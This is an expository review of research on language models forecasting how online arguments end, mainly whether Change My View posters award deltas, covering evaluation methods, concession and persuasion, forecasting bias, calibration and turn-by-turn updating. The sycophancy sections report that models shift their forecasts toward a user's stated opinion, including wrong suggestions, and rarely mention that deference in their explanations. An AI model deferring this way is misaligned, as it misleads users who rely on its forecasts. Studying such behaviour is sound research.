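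The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation. They fitted the models on nine-tenths of the discussions, tested them on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every discussion had been tested once. They kept each discussion whole, so its replies could not appear in both the fitting and test parts. The predictions needed for a Brier score should therefore already exist. It would be most useful to compare the base rate, Llama's forecast, the strategies and the combination on the same discussions.

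A fair comparison with Llama would also have to use only replies from before the cut. Llama's forecast rests on part of a discussion, but Freeborn and colleagues write that they coded "each reply". If the labels include later replies, the combined model has information that no forecaster could have had at the time, and its advantage over Llama comes partly from that. Including the poster's own replies would be a bigger problem, because a poster who writes "fair point, I hadn't considered that" is conceding and is about to award a delta. The researchers interpret the results as being about challengers' replies, and a count of how many labels came from posters could confirm that.

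The p-values are also less reliable if the models treated several replies from one discussion as separate cases. These replies share a poster, a topic and possibly an outcome, so they carry less information than the same number of replies from different discussions. Keeping all replies from a discussion in the same cross-validation fold makes the test of the predictions fairer, but it doesn't correct the p-values.

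### Does conceding a point persuade anyone?

In one example from the forum, a poster argued that a well-paid job you dislike is better than a badly paid one you enjoy. One reply failed to change the poster's mind. It opened by telling the poster that their thinking had a problem because they had left out happiness. Another reply, which won a delta, began by agreeing that moving from an enjoyable job at $25,000 to a dull one at $70,000 would probably make a person happier. It then argued that extra money matters less after a certain level of comfort, and its writer described turning down a better-paid offer.

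The companion paper offers an explanation for the difference. People judge evidence in the light of background assumptions, such as whether the other person understands the problem. Call such an assumption M and the disputed claim P. If two people agree on how likely P is when M is true and when M is false, then after they have seen the evidence E,

gap on P = [Pr(P | M) − Pr(P | ¬M)] × (gap on M).

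Suppose P is 80% likely if the challenger understands the problem and 30% likely if not. The challenger is 90% sure of understanding it, and the poster is 30% sure that the challenger does, so their probabilities for P differ by 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 percentage points. If a concession makes the poster 70% sure, the difference falls to 10 points.

Freeborn and colleagues add that narrowing the gap on M before the evidence arrives guarantees a proportional reduction in disagreement afterwards. This is too strong, because the reduction need not be proportional. For example, if the evidence is nine times as likely when M is true as when it is false, two people who start with probabilities for M of 90% and 10% end at about 99% and 50%. If the second person had started at 50%, they would have ended at 90%, so halving the initial gap cuts the final gap by about four-fifths. Disagreement afterwards is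 still smaller when one person first moves towards the other, and the argument depends only on that.

Nobody measured the posters' background assumptions, though, so the data can't show that this happened. The successful reply about the two jobs differs from the failed one in conceding a point, but also in having a more precise argument and a personal story. The story may matter least, since two earlier studies that Nabhani and colleagues cite found no strong link between stories and persuasion on the forum. To find out whether the concession mattered, a researcher would have to post the same argument with and without it.

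Freeborn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for the length of a reply, its position in the discussion or the topic. Each could produce the same pattern. Longer replies and earlier challengers do better on the forum, and a reply that first grants a point and then argues against the rest will tend to be longer. The researchers argue that length shouldn't interact with Llama's forecast, but they don't test this, and length may well help more when the poster is already wavering. They also argue that concession isn't just politeness, because appeals to credibility are socially positive too and had no clear effect. This is weak evidence, since mentioning one's qualifications isn't especially polite.

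The labels are another source of doubt. The researchers checked a random sample of 200 replies and judged the labels to be good for concession and challenge and moderate for empathy. A formal study of how well human coders agree is under way. The researchers argue that errors in the labels should weaken the associations instead of creating them. This is true of purely random errors, but language models' errors aren't always random. If a model tends to label a thoughtful disagreement as concession and a crude one as challenge, the coefficient for concession will partly reflect the quality of the argument.

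Language models produced both the forecasts and the labels, which makes it harder to tell what the labels add. The researchers used separate prompts, and the forecasting model was not given the labels, so it could not copy them. But models from the same family can misread the same reply in the same way even when their prompts differ. Labels from human coders, even for a few hundred replies, would be a better safeguard.

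Other work on the same forum supports some of the coefficients more than others, and the negative one for logical reasoning and evidence is the least secure. Freeborn and colleagues warn that this category may pick up replies that merely mention evidence. Tan and colleagues found that replies with links did better, and *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) also found a positive association between links and deltas after controlling for length. The 2026 study also found that replies with more definite wording, such as "certainly" and "nothing", did slightly better with human posters, which fits poorly with the idea that softness persuades. But a reply can use definite wording and still concede a point.

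Even a well-established effect might be specific to Change My View. People who post there write fluent English, have chosen to hear the other side, and accept rules that require good faith. A concession may encourage these posters to reconsider but only reassure people who haven't asked to be challenged.

### Other recent predictions of deltas

Two more studies from 2026 tested language models, some of them much newer than Llama 3.1, on predicting deltas. Both used pairs of replies in which one reply succeeded. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* drew 3,016 pairs from 2,262 posts. It counted only replies that won a delta without further discussion. Eight models judged whether each reply would change the poster's view, without seeing the other reply in the pair.

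The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When the models played the poster, kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Because exactly half the replies succeeded, these values correspond to accuracies of about 54% and 59%.

Models with similar accuracy made very different mistakes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted replies in 37.6% of all judgments and wrongly rejected them in 8.0%. For the Chinese model GLM-4.7, the figures were 13.4% and 30.9%. These rates imply that Gemini accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM about 33%. Gemini was slightly less accurate, but its F1 works out at 0.65 against GLM's 0.46, and accepting every reply would have given 0.67. Frequent acceptance probably also explains the scaled Llama models' F1.

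The models in the study may do badly partly because they preferred replies that stayed close to the original post, while posters were more likely to reward replies that used words not found in it, as Tan and colleagues had found. The models also agreed with one another much more than with the posters, so averaging their forecasts would cancel out fewer errors than one might hope.

In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) returned to the task of picking the winner from two replies. They had a language model compare 300 exchanges in pairs and describe how they differed, then grouped the descriptions into 29 features, such as concrete illustrations or a confrontational tone. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, rated every exchange on each feature from 0 to 10, and a logistic model used the ratings to choose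 between replies. They tested this method on 800 new pairs.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues' features from 2016 | 63.8% |
| The 29 discovered features | 62.6% |
| The 16 most reliable of these | 62.1% |
| Length of the reply alone | 59.3% |
| Asking a language model directly | 56.9% |

Most of these results have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the order of the top three means little. After a decade of progress, language models had no clear advantage over hand-built measures of word overlap and style. Asking a model which reply had won did no better than counting words. Language models were more useful for describing replies than for judging them, provided that a statistical model then learned from real outcomes which descriptions mattered. Freeborn and colleagues' strategy models take a similar approach.

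The features only partly support the findings of Freeborn and colleagues. A confrontational tone was associated with failure, as their coefficient for challenge would suggest, but the association was not statistically significant. Features about evidence and cases had stronger positive associations with success than features about tone and appeals, which is nearly the opposite of what they found.

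These accuracies can't be compared with Llama's skill scores, because one reply in each pair is known to have succeeded. A model with 62% accuracy on pairs might have no skill on unfinished discussions. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* is closer to forecasting, because its models judged one reply at a time. A supplementary analysis collected ratings of belief change from 0 to 100, but used them to study which features influenced the models. Comparing those ratings with the posters' deltas would give a Brier score, but only for single replies in a sample where half succeed.

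## Experiments that vary the question and the user's stated opinion

A model may forecast poorly because it misreads the conversation or because of how the question is worded. To tell these causes apart, researchers keep the partial conversations the same and change the question or add the user's opinion. These experiments used the older collections of attacks, negotiations and charity appeals, not deltas, so they provide only indirect evidence about persuasion.

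### Forecasts of unpleasant outcomes

Sicilia and colleagues ran tests on eight collections of conversations and looked separately at personal attacks, unhappy negotiators and refusals to donate. On average, GPT-4's direct forecasts of these outcomes were too low by about 11 percentage points, and Llama 2 70B's by about 6.

Across all eight collections, both models' forecasts were only about one point too low on average, though opposite errors may partly cancel in that figure. The usual question about a charity appeal is whether the target will donate, and a model that puts refusals 11 points too low puts donations 11 points too high. A persuader who relied on it would be too optimistic.

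The researchers suggest that the bias may come from preference training, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. If people dislike reading about attacks and refusals, the model may learn to avoid predicting them. Sicilia and Alikhani add that a model trained to avoid harm may not distinguish predicting harm from promoting it.

The results for smaller models fit this idea only loosely. Llama 2 7B's forecasts of unpleasant outcomes were 0.4 points too low, although Meta used preference training on that model too. The 7B Zephyr model's forecasts were 10.6 points too low, perhaps because it had learned from a larger model with the same bias. But the 1B model's forecasts were 3.5 points too high, although it was trained in the same style.

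Sicilia and Alikhani say they can't confirm what causes the bias, because the developers don't disclose their training data and methods. The bias could also come from the text that models learn from before preference training. A better test would run the same model on the same conversations before and after preference training.

Another possible explanation is that personal attacks are much rarer in ordinary discussions than in these collections, so a model that assumed the ordinary rate would forecast too few of them. But this can't easily explain the refusals to donate, and many of GPT-4's prompts stated a base rate.

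### A rating instead of yes or no

Sicilia and Alikhani tested whether a graded answer would reduce the bias. They gave five models 200 partial conversations from Wikipedia and 200 from Change My View, and asked whether each would end in a personal attack. In one prompt they asked for yes or no, and in the other for a rating from 1 to 10, counting 6 or more as yes. In both, they told the model to reason step by step in under 100 words.

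| Model | Accuracy, yes/no | Accuracy, rating | Bias, yes/no | Bias, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.75% | 62.75% | +9 points | +11 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.25% | 61.75% | −1 | −1 |
| Mistral 7B | 51.75% | 52.75% | −41 | −36 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 53.5% | 58.75% | −38 | −29 |
| Qwen2 72B | 48.5% | 51.5% | −49 | −41 |
| Average | 56.35% | 57.5% | −24 | −19 |

Bias here is the share of conversations in which the model predicted an attack minus the share that ended in one. Only Mixtral's gain in accuracy was statistically significant. The reductions in bias for Mixtral and Qwen2 were also significant, but both models still predicted far too few attacks. On the Change My View discussions, the three models with a consistent negative bias underestimated attacks most when the topic was ethics and morality.

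The researchers suggest that the Llama models gained nothing because they were already predicting nearly as well as the text allows. For comparison, they cite a specialised program, trained on this kind of data, that reached about 64% on a slightly easier version of the task.

The paper describes each collection as half attacks, but its scores imply about 120 attacks in the 200 conversations from Change My View and about 108 in the 200 from Wikipedia. For example, Llama 3.1 8B was right 58% of the time on Change My View with yes-or-no answers, so it made 84 mistakes. Its bias was +21 points, meaning it predicted 42 more attacks than there were, so 63 of the mistakes were false alarms and 21 were missed attacks. To reach its F1 of 0.702, it must have correctly predicted about 99 attacks, which with the 21 it missed makes about 120. The other models' scores give similar totals. Predicting an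 attack every time would therefore have been right in about 57% of the 400 conversations, the same as the models' average accuracy with ratings.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the ratings make good probabilities, because the researchers turned them back into yes or no before scoring them.

An advantage of ratings is that researchers can apply post-hoc scaling to them. Sicilia and Alikhani fitted the two scaling parameters on 50 conversations from each collection and tested on the rest. Average bias went from −20 points to +3, and average F1 rose from 0.538 to 0.673.

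Large errors in both directions cancel out in the average of +3. Scaling moved Mixtral's bias on Change My View from −22 points to +36, and Qwen2's on Wikipedia from −40 to +23. The average size of the bias, regardless of direction, fell by about half, from about 25 points to 13.

A bias of +36 points means that Mixtral predicted an attack in nearly every discussion. Even so, its F1 rose from 0.620 to 0.779, the highest of any model on that collection. Frequent yes answers raised F1 here, as they probably did for the scaled Llama models in Freeborn and colleagues' test.

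The researchers blame such overshooting on fitting the parameters to only 50 examples. The coarse rating scale may also contribute. When the final answer is yes or no, scaling can only change which ratings count as yes. If a model gives a third of conversations a 3, moving the cutoff past 3 changes a third of its answers from no to yes.

### When the user suggests an answer

Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2025), in *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, tested how a user's stated opinion affects a model's forecast. They used 800 partial conversations, 200 each from the Wikipedia disputes, Change My View, the negotiations over camping supplies and the charity appeals. Each model answered with no suggestion from the user, with a correct suggestion and with an incorrect one. When making a suggestion, the user gave an answer and said they were curious to hear the model's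 thoughts.

The preprint, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024), lists the accuracies.

| Model | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.9% | 16.6% | 93.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.6% | 11.4% | 92.4% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 57.6% | 19.1% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 55.3% | 34.3% | 73.3% |

Wrong suggestions cut accuracy by 21 to 45 percentage points. Each question has only two answers, so the table also shows how often the models agreed with the user. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 93% of correct suggestions and 83% of wrong ones, so its answer depended far more on the user's opinion than on whether the conversation supported that opinion.

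Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy less on factual and reasoning questions, by 7 to 20 points. The researchers suspect that models accept suggestions more easily when the outcome is uncertain. If so, forecasts of persuasion would be especially vulnerable to wrong suggestions.

Some prompts also stated how sure the user was. When the user was wrong but claimed to be only "about 20% sure", Qwen2's accuracy fell by 17 points, compared with 21 when the user stated no confidence. Mixtral's fell by 35 points instead of 38, while Llama's and Mistral's fell slightly more than they had without a stated confidence. The researchers see the results for the larger models as a sign that hedging helps. But all four models moved towards the user's suggestion, and a model that took the statement literally would have moved away from it, because someone who is 20% sure of one answer to a yes-or-no question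 is 80% sure of the other.

The models' explanations gave users little sign that a forecast followed a wrong suggestion. Six graduate students each read 20 of Qwen2's forecasts with their explanations, half of them written after a wrong suggestion that the students couldn't see. The students imagined disagreeing with the model and rated how likely they would be to change their opinion. Their ratings didn't differ significantly between the two halves, and only 1.5% of the explanations mentioned the user's suggestion.

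### A score for confidence in the answer

The sycophancy study reports Brier scores, but they measure something different from those for conversation forecasts. The model answers yes or no, and a separate probability, P̂, estimates the chance that this answer is correct. The score is

BS = average of (P̂ − ACC)²,

where ACC is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose a model answers that a target will donate, and P̂ is 20%. If the target refuses, the score is 0.04, which is very good, although the answer was wrong. The skill score likewise uses the model's average accuracy as its reference, not the base rate of the outcome.

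The researchers found that user suggestions generally improved the Brier score, even when they made the answers much less accurate. In one comparison where every suggestion was wrong, the score fell from 0.286 without suggestions to 0.186 with them. A model that nearly always follows wrong suggestions will nearly always give wrong answers, so its mistakes are easy to predict.

This result could occur even if the confidence estimates contained no information about individual conversations. The four models' average accuracy was about 56% without suggestions and 20% with wrong ones. Someone who gave every answer in both groups a 38% chance of being right would score about 0.278 without suggestions and 0.194 with wrong ones, close to the published figures.

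To estimate P̂, the researchers normally apply standard scaling to Z, a number derived from the model's confidence. Their modified method, SyRoUP, adds what the user did:

log(P̂ / (1 − P̂)) = αZ + β + γ₁·u + Z(γ₂·u).

Without the two γ terms, this is standard scaling, with α and β as its parameters. The list u marks one of four situations: no suggestion, or a suggestion with unstated, low, or high confidence. The γ terms change the intercept and slope for each situation, so the method in effect fits a separate scaling formula to each. If answers given with the same confidence are right 60% of the time without a suggestion and 30% of the time after a low-confidence suggestion, SyRoUP can produce both figures, while standard scaling can only produce a single figure in between.

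SyRoUP helped when users' stated confidence matched how often they were right. Skill rose from −0.6% to 5.0% when confidence was taken from the probability of the answer's tokens, and from 2.1% to 3.5% when the model stated its confidence as a number. When users were right half the time regardless of their stated confidence, SyRoUP made little difference or did slightly worse than standard scaling.

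The four situations also leave out whether the model agreed with the user, which seems an obvious thing to include. SyRoUP estimates how far to trust an answer but doesn't stop the user's opinion from changing that answer.

### Separating deference from a reasonable update

If a friend has read the same discussion and expects the poster to give in, that may be a good reason to raise a forecast a little. The 2026 revision of *BASIL* separates this kind of adjustment from deference to the user by asking a model for the same probability in three ways. One prompt contains no opinion, one says that a named third person believes the outcome will happen, and one says "I believe" it will. The third person and the user give the same reason and have no stated expertise, so the model has little basis for trusting one more than the other. The paper measures sycophancy as how much further the forecast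 moves towards the user's opinion than towards the third person's.

Some small tests on Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, with slightly different wording, show the distinction. When the prompt said that someone "thinks" the outcome will happen, the change was −0.11 for a third person and +0.48 for the user. If these figures are changes in log-odds, they would move a 50% forecast to 47% for the third person and 62% for the user. With "is pretty sure" instead of "thinks", the forecasts would be 56% and 75%.

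The comparison is imperfect because someone who supplies a conversation may know more about it than a stranger does, for example from having taken part. Some of the extra movement could therefore be a sensible inference.

Overall, across the six models in the main experiments, the user's opinion moved forecasts significantly more than a third person's did. When the researchers asked for a percentage once, the reported shift in log-odds was 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B, 0.40 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and 0.15 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, the newest of the six. These shifts would move a 50% forecast to about 76%, 60% and 54%. When the researchers averaged several answers, the shift was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.18 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

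These figures combine conversation forecasts with judgments about morality and what different cultures find acceptable. *BASIL* gives no separate result for conversation forecasts, so a model's shift on those could be larger or smaller. If the sycophancy study is a guide, it may well be larger, because suggestions had more effect on conversation forecasts than on factual questions.

*BASIL* also measures whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. The researchers invent an event E that should make the outcome X more likely, such as both negotiators being willing to compromise. They ask the model for the probability of X, of E, and of E if X happens, then use Bayes' rule to calculate what its forecast should be once it learns of E:

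P(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) / P(E).

If the model gives 40% for X, 50% for E and 60% for E if X happens, its forecast for X if E happens should be 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.5, or 48%. An answer of 60% is therefore 12 points too high, and if the user's opinion raises it to 65%, the error grows to 17 points. The user's opinion can also make the model more consistent by accident, for example by raising an answer of 40%, which is too low, to 46%.

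This check doesn't require a record of how the conversation ended, so it is useful when the outcome can't be established. But consistent probabilities can still be wrong. The check also depends on the quality of the invented events. Two people judged whether these events were coherent and plausible and made the outcome more likely, and they approved only 80% and 74% of those written for conversations.

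The researchers report that sycophancy increased the error when a model had already moved too far. This follows from the definitions, since raising a number that is already too high takes it further from the target, so only the size of the increase is informative. The increase was about 3 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 10 for GPT-4o mini. Over all cases, the error of both models barely changed, because accidental corrections offset these increases.

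Extra training on consistent answers reduced the inconsistency, but its effect on sycophancy depended on whether the researchers asked once or averaged several answers. One method cut Llama 3.2 1B's shift from 1.16 to 0.03 when they asked once, but increased it from 0.48 to 0.77 when they averaged. Another method, tested on the 3B model, had the opposite effects.

### A forecaster used by one side of an argument

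Suppose a challenger on Change My View pastes a discussion into a model, writes that the poster seems close to giving in, and asks for the chance of a delta. The poster pastes in the same discussion and asks the same question, but writes that nothing so far has been convincing. The model may give each of them the forecast they expect.

The accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B show how often this could happen with a yes-or-no answer. On the same conversations, it agreed with 93% of correct suggestions and 83% of wrong ones, so it must have agreed with both in at least three-quarters of them. For Qwen2, the same calculation gives at least 39%. Newer models may do much better, as Claude Haiku 4.5's small shift suggests, but nobody has repeated the experiment with them on conversations alone.

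Telling a model only that the user took part in the conversation may do less harm than telling it the user's opinion. An earlier version of *BASIL* tested this by telling four models that the user was personally involved in the situation. When asked directly for a probability, only Microsoft's Phi-4 became significantly more inconsistent.

Post-hoc scaling can't solve the problem if the researcher fits it on prompts without opinions. It would adjust the challenger's inflated forecast and the poster's deflated one with the same two parameters, without distinguishing between them. SyRoUP's categories wouldn't distinguish them either, because they record the user's confidence but not which side the user is on.

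The simplest precaution is to leave the opinion out and label the speakers neutrally. A challenger can also ask twice in separate conversations, once claiming to expect a delta and once claiming not to. If the forecast moves from 70% to 40%, the challenger's stated opinion has a large effect, and the average of 55% isn't necessarily what the model would have answered without it. Two similar forecasts would suggest that the model isn't deferring much to the challenger, but both could still be too high if the model tends to avoid predicting a refusal.

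## Forecasts updated at every turn and used in live conversations

A challenger who asks a model for a forecast will probably ask again after the poster's next reply. Evaluating the model at only one random point in each conversation can't test how well it revises its forecast, and the mix of conversations differs from the mix in live monitoring. Most research on forecasts updated at every turn has been about hostility rather than persuasion, but its methods would also work for predicting deltas.

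### One warning per conversation

Tran and colleagues define a running forecast as

ŷ_t = P(event | conversation(t)),

where conversation(t) is everything written up to time t. The model produces a new ŷ_t after every comment. As with CRAFT, a single forecast above a threshold T counts as a prediction of the event, even if the model later drops back to 5%.

They tested 13 models on 19,578 Change My View conversations from 2015 to 2022. Half ended with a comment that a moderator removed for rudeness, and each of these was paired with a civil conversation of similar length from the same post. The models never saw the last comment. The table gives results for four of the models. Mean horizon is the average number of comments by which the first warning preceded the removed comment.

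| Model | Accuracy | False alarms among civil conversations | Mean horizon | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 62.8% | 55.5% | 4.7 | +4.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 70.5% | 37.5% | 4.1 | +2.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 34.6% | 4.0 | +2.9 |
| Gemma2 9B | 71.0% | 34.2% | 3.9 | +1.8 |

Gemma2 was the most accurate. CRAFT, the oldest system, gave the earliest warnings, but it also warned about more than half of the civil conversations. Early warnings are therefore impressive only if the false alarm rate is low.

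Recovery measures whether a model was right to withdraw its warnings. In one discussion that Tran and colleagues print, a commenter tells the poster that their "entire premise is a non sequitur". The poster calmly explains what they meant, and no attack follows. A good forecaster might warn after the first comment but should withdraw the warning after the poster's answer. The formula is

Recovery = CR/N − IR/N,

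where N is the number of test conversations. CR counts the civil conversations in which the model warned but ended below the threshold, and IR counts the conversations in which it did the same and an attack followed.

Mistral withdrew its warning in 13.3% of conversations and was right in 61% of them. Gemma2 withdrew its warning in 15.0% and was right in 56%. Their accuracies differ by only 0.3 points, so comparing accuracy alone would have missed this difference in withdrawals. But the gap in recovery is only about 43 of some 3,900 test conversations, and it shrinks to 0.2 points on both an older Change My View collection and the Wikipedia disputes.

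Tran and colleagues also show that recovery equals the accuracy of the model's last forecast minus its accuracy under the one-warning rule. The last forecast and the one-warning rule can disagree only when a model withdraws a warning, and then exactly one of them is right. Gemma2's last forecasts were therefore about 72.8% accurate and Mistral's about 73.6%. A weakness of the measure is that a model can score high on recovery because its early forecasts are useless. For example, a model that warned about every conversation at the first comment would be 50% accurate under the one-warning rule. If its last forecasts were 73% accurate, its recovery would be +23, far above any real model's.

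Recovery is more informative when read alongside accuracy. When the researchers let Gemma2 see only the latest comment, its accuracy fell from 71.0% to 68.7%, but its recovery fell from +1.8 to −4.7. Without the earlier comments, it often predicted after one polite message that the danger had passed.

None of these measures tests calibration, because they depend only on which side of the threshold each forecast falls. For example, squaring every forecast and the threshold would turn an 80% forecast into 64% and a 65% threshold into about 42%, but accuracy, horizon and recovery would stay the same. The researchers chose each threshold to maximise accuracy on separate data. The thresholds for the six best models averaged 65%, and using 50% instead lowered accuracy by between 1.3 and 3.6 points.

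### What a consistent series of forecasts looks like

A forecaster who expects to be more confident after the next reply should already be more confident now. If the forecast is the true chance of the outcome given everything written so far, the next forecast must on average equal the present one:

E[p_{t+1} | everything up to turn t] = p_t.

Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. Individual forecasts can still rise or fall sharply, as long as nobody could have predicted the direction from what was already known.

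Forecasts can be calibrated at every turn and still change in predictable ways. Suppose a forecaster separates discussions at turn 3 into one group with a 60% chance of a delta and another with a 17% chance, then discards that information and gives every discussion the base rate of 30% at turn 5. Its forecasts are calibrated at both turns, but the 60% forecasts predictably fall and the 17% forecasts predictably rise.

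Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this property into a test of how much forecasts move. Because the next forecast equals the present one on average, the expected squared change in one step is

E[(p_{t+1} − p_t)²] = E[p_{t+1}²] − p_t².

When we add up all the steps, the middle terms cancel and leave E[p_end²] − p², where p is the first forecast. Once the outcome is known, the last forecast is 0 or 1, so it equals its own square and its expected square is p. The expected sum of squared changes is therefore p − p², or p(1 − p).

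Suppose the forecasts for one discussion are 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and then 0, when the discussion ends without the poster awarding a delta. The changes are +0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, and their squares add up to 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.21. This happens to equal 0.3 × 0.7, but the equality holds for the average over many discussions, not for each one. The table shows all the ways the discussion could have gone for an invented forecaster who is right about every probability.

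| Series of forecasts | Chance of this series | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0 | 15% | 0.21 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 1 | 10% | 0.41 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0 | 10% | 0.41 |
| 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 1 | 15% | 0.21 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 45% | 0.05 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 1 | 5% | 0.85 |

The sums range from 0.05 to 0.85, and their average, weighted by probability, is 0.21. A much higher average over many discussions would suggest that the forecaster changes its forecasts too much after each reply, and a much lower one would suggest that it changes them too little.

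One discussion is rarely enough to show that a forecaster updates badly. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for a forecaster who starts at 50%, the sum should exceed 2.69 in at most 5% of cases, so only extreme swings are conclusive. The forecasts from one discussion can never show that a forecaster moves too little, because some good forecasts move towards certainty in tiny steps.

The test also works before the outcome is known, because over any stretch of a discussion the expected sum of squared changes in the forecast p should equal the expected fall in p(1 − p). But a forecaster who says 30% at every turn passes this version whatever the base rate is, since both quantities are zero, so checking whether the forecasts are at the right level still requires outcomes.

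Suppose the forecast is 30% and there is a 10% chance that the poster awards a delta in the next comment. If the comment contains no delta, the forecast should fall to 0.2/0.9, or about 22%. Most steps in a good series of forecasts will therefore be small declines, balanced by an occasional jump to 100%. A researcher who discarded the comments that award deltas, to avoid leaking the outcome, would see only the declines and could wrongly conclude that the forecasts were inconsistent.

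The same property gives a calibration check for warnings. If a consistent forecaster starts every discussion at 30%, its forecasts can reach 60% in at most half of them, and at least 60% of the discussions that reach that level should end in a delta. Gemma2 would probably pass a similar check, since 69.1% of the conversations it warned about ended in an attack and the best models' thresholds averaged 65%. But a model whose probabilities were much too low would also pass.

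### Tests on people and language models

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to forecasts of nearly 300 geopolitical events, made by more than 3,000 people between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved about 20% more than they should have. Prices on a large sports betting market came close to equality after the researchers removed very rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applies a related test to language models. Six models reasoned step by step about questions from three sources, including Change My View, while GPT-4o estimated how strongly each model believed a claim at each step. The score measures whether the current belief predicts the next change in belief. It is zero for a consistent reasoner, positive if beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, and negative if they tend to move back.

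The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and source. It averaged 0.103 on Change My View and 0.037 on questions about future events. A score of 0.103 means that when a model's belief was ten percentage points higher, its next change was, on average, about one point more upward. The models were updating their own opinions, on speed limits for example, and no challenger was supplying new arguments. This gives some reason to suspect that a model forecasting someone else's change of mind might stick to its first guess, but that was not tested.

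Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found the opposite, that models overreacted to new results. The five models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose chemistry and biology experiments and saw the results in batches. All five overreacted, especially to the first batch. New information also arrives at every turn of a conversation, but replies in an argument are far harder to interpret than measurements.

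Akke and colleagues also found that random error in the measured beliefs makes even a rational forecaster appear to overreact. If each forecast has an independent error with variance σ², every change between two forecasts adds 2σ² to the expected sum of squared changes. Direct forecasts have this kind of error because they vary from one answer to the next. If the error has a standard deviation of five percentage points, each change adds 0.005, and twenty changes add 0.10, nearly half of the 0.21 expected for a forecast that starts at 30%. Akke and colleagues corrected for this error and still found overreaction. It can't easily explain He and colleagues' results either, since it lowers their score and most of their scores were positive.

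A forecaster should also become more accurate as it learns more. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tracked agents that search for information about future events and revise their forecasts. On 229 questions, one agent's Brier score improved from 0.200 to 0.160, though not steadily, and greater confidence did not always come with a better forecast. If an ideal forecaster's score fell by 0.040, the squared changes in its forecasts, summed over each question, would also average 0.040. A much larger average would mean that part of the movement added no accuracy.

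Researchers can also compare a model's revisions with those of a crowd. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) does this for news events, because the final outcome can't show what the probability should have been earlier. No such crowd exists for Change My View, but researchers could create one by asking a few dozen readers for a new forecast after every comment.

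### ConvoWizard on Change My View

In *Thread With Caution*, Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022) showed people a running forecast while they were arguing. When a participant clicked "reply" on Change My View, the browser extension ConvoWizard sent the discussion so far to CRAFT and showed a red warning if the risk score was above 0.55. While the participant typed, it rescored the discussion every five seconds with the draft included and showed whether the draft raised or lowered the tension.

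The researchers ran the study with the forum's moderators and accepted only people with a history of taking part there. In the first 30 days everyone had the full tool, and 47 people finished this phase. In the next 60 days the extension randomly showed or hid the forecasts for each discussion, recording the scores either way, and 14 people finished. The researchers then paired replies written with the forecasts with replies written without them, matching by author and level of risk, which left 334 pairs.

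| Discussions that CRAFT rated as risky | Forecast hidden | Forecast shown |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent on a reply | 174.2 seconds | 189.5 seconds |
| Correlation between time spent and the draft's risk score | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Replies classed as formal | 81.8% | 87.1% |
| Sentences that were questions | 15.3% | 20.4% |

The risk score tended to rise slightly as people wrote without a warning and to fall as they wrote with one. The differences were small but statistically significant. In discussions that CRAFT rated as safe, the differences in time, formality and questions were not significant.

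CRAFT both gave the warnings and measured the improvement, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean a calmer discussion. One participant "kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange", and another avoided words such as "you" that seemed to trigger the tool, whether or not the message was confrontational. CRAFT learned which words tend to come before hostility in ordinary discussions, and that association may no longer hold if people remove those words just to lower the score.

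Of the people who finished the first phase, 68.1% thought the tool judged risk at least as well as they did, and just over half said it had stopped them from posting something they would have regretted. But 61.7% said false alarms were a common problem. One participant complained that the feedback on drafts "flipflopped regularly" and ended up paying little attention to it. The movement test could show whether the scores swing more than the information in each comment justifies.

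Chang and colleagues didn't measure whether fewer discussions turned hostile or whether the revised replies were more or less persuasive. They leave the question of persuasiveness to future work.

### Pivotal moments in crisis counselling

A running forecast can also show when the next reply matters most. Nguyen, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Hanging in the Balance*, studied conversations from Crisis Text Line, a US service that offers counselling by text message. They forecast whether the person in crisis would abandon the conversation before it was over. At each point where the counsellor was about to write, a language model generated ten possible replies, and a separate forecaster estimated the chance of abandonment after each of them. The variance of the ten forecasts measures how pivotal the moment is:

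PIV_k = Var[P(outcome | u₁, …, u_k, u′)].

u₁ to u_k are the messages so far and u′ is one of the simulated replies. The variance is close to zero if the chance of abandonment is about 40% whatever the counsellor writes. If the chance ranges from 10% to 70% depending on the reply, the variance is high and the choice of reply seems to matter a great deal.

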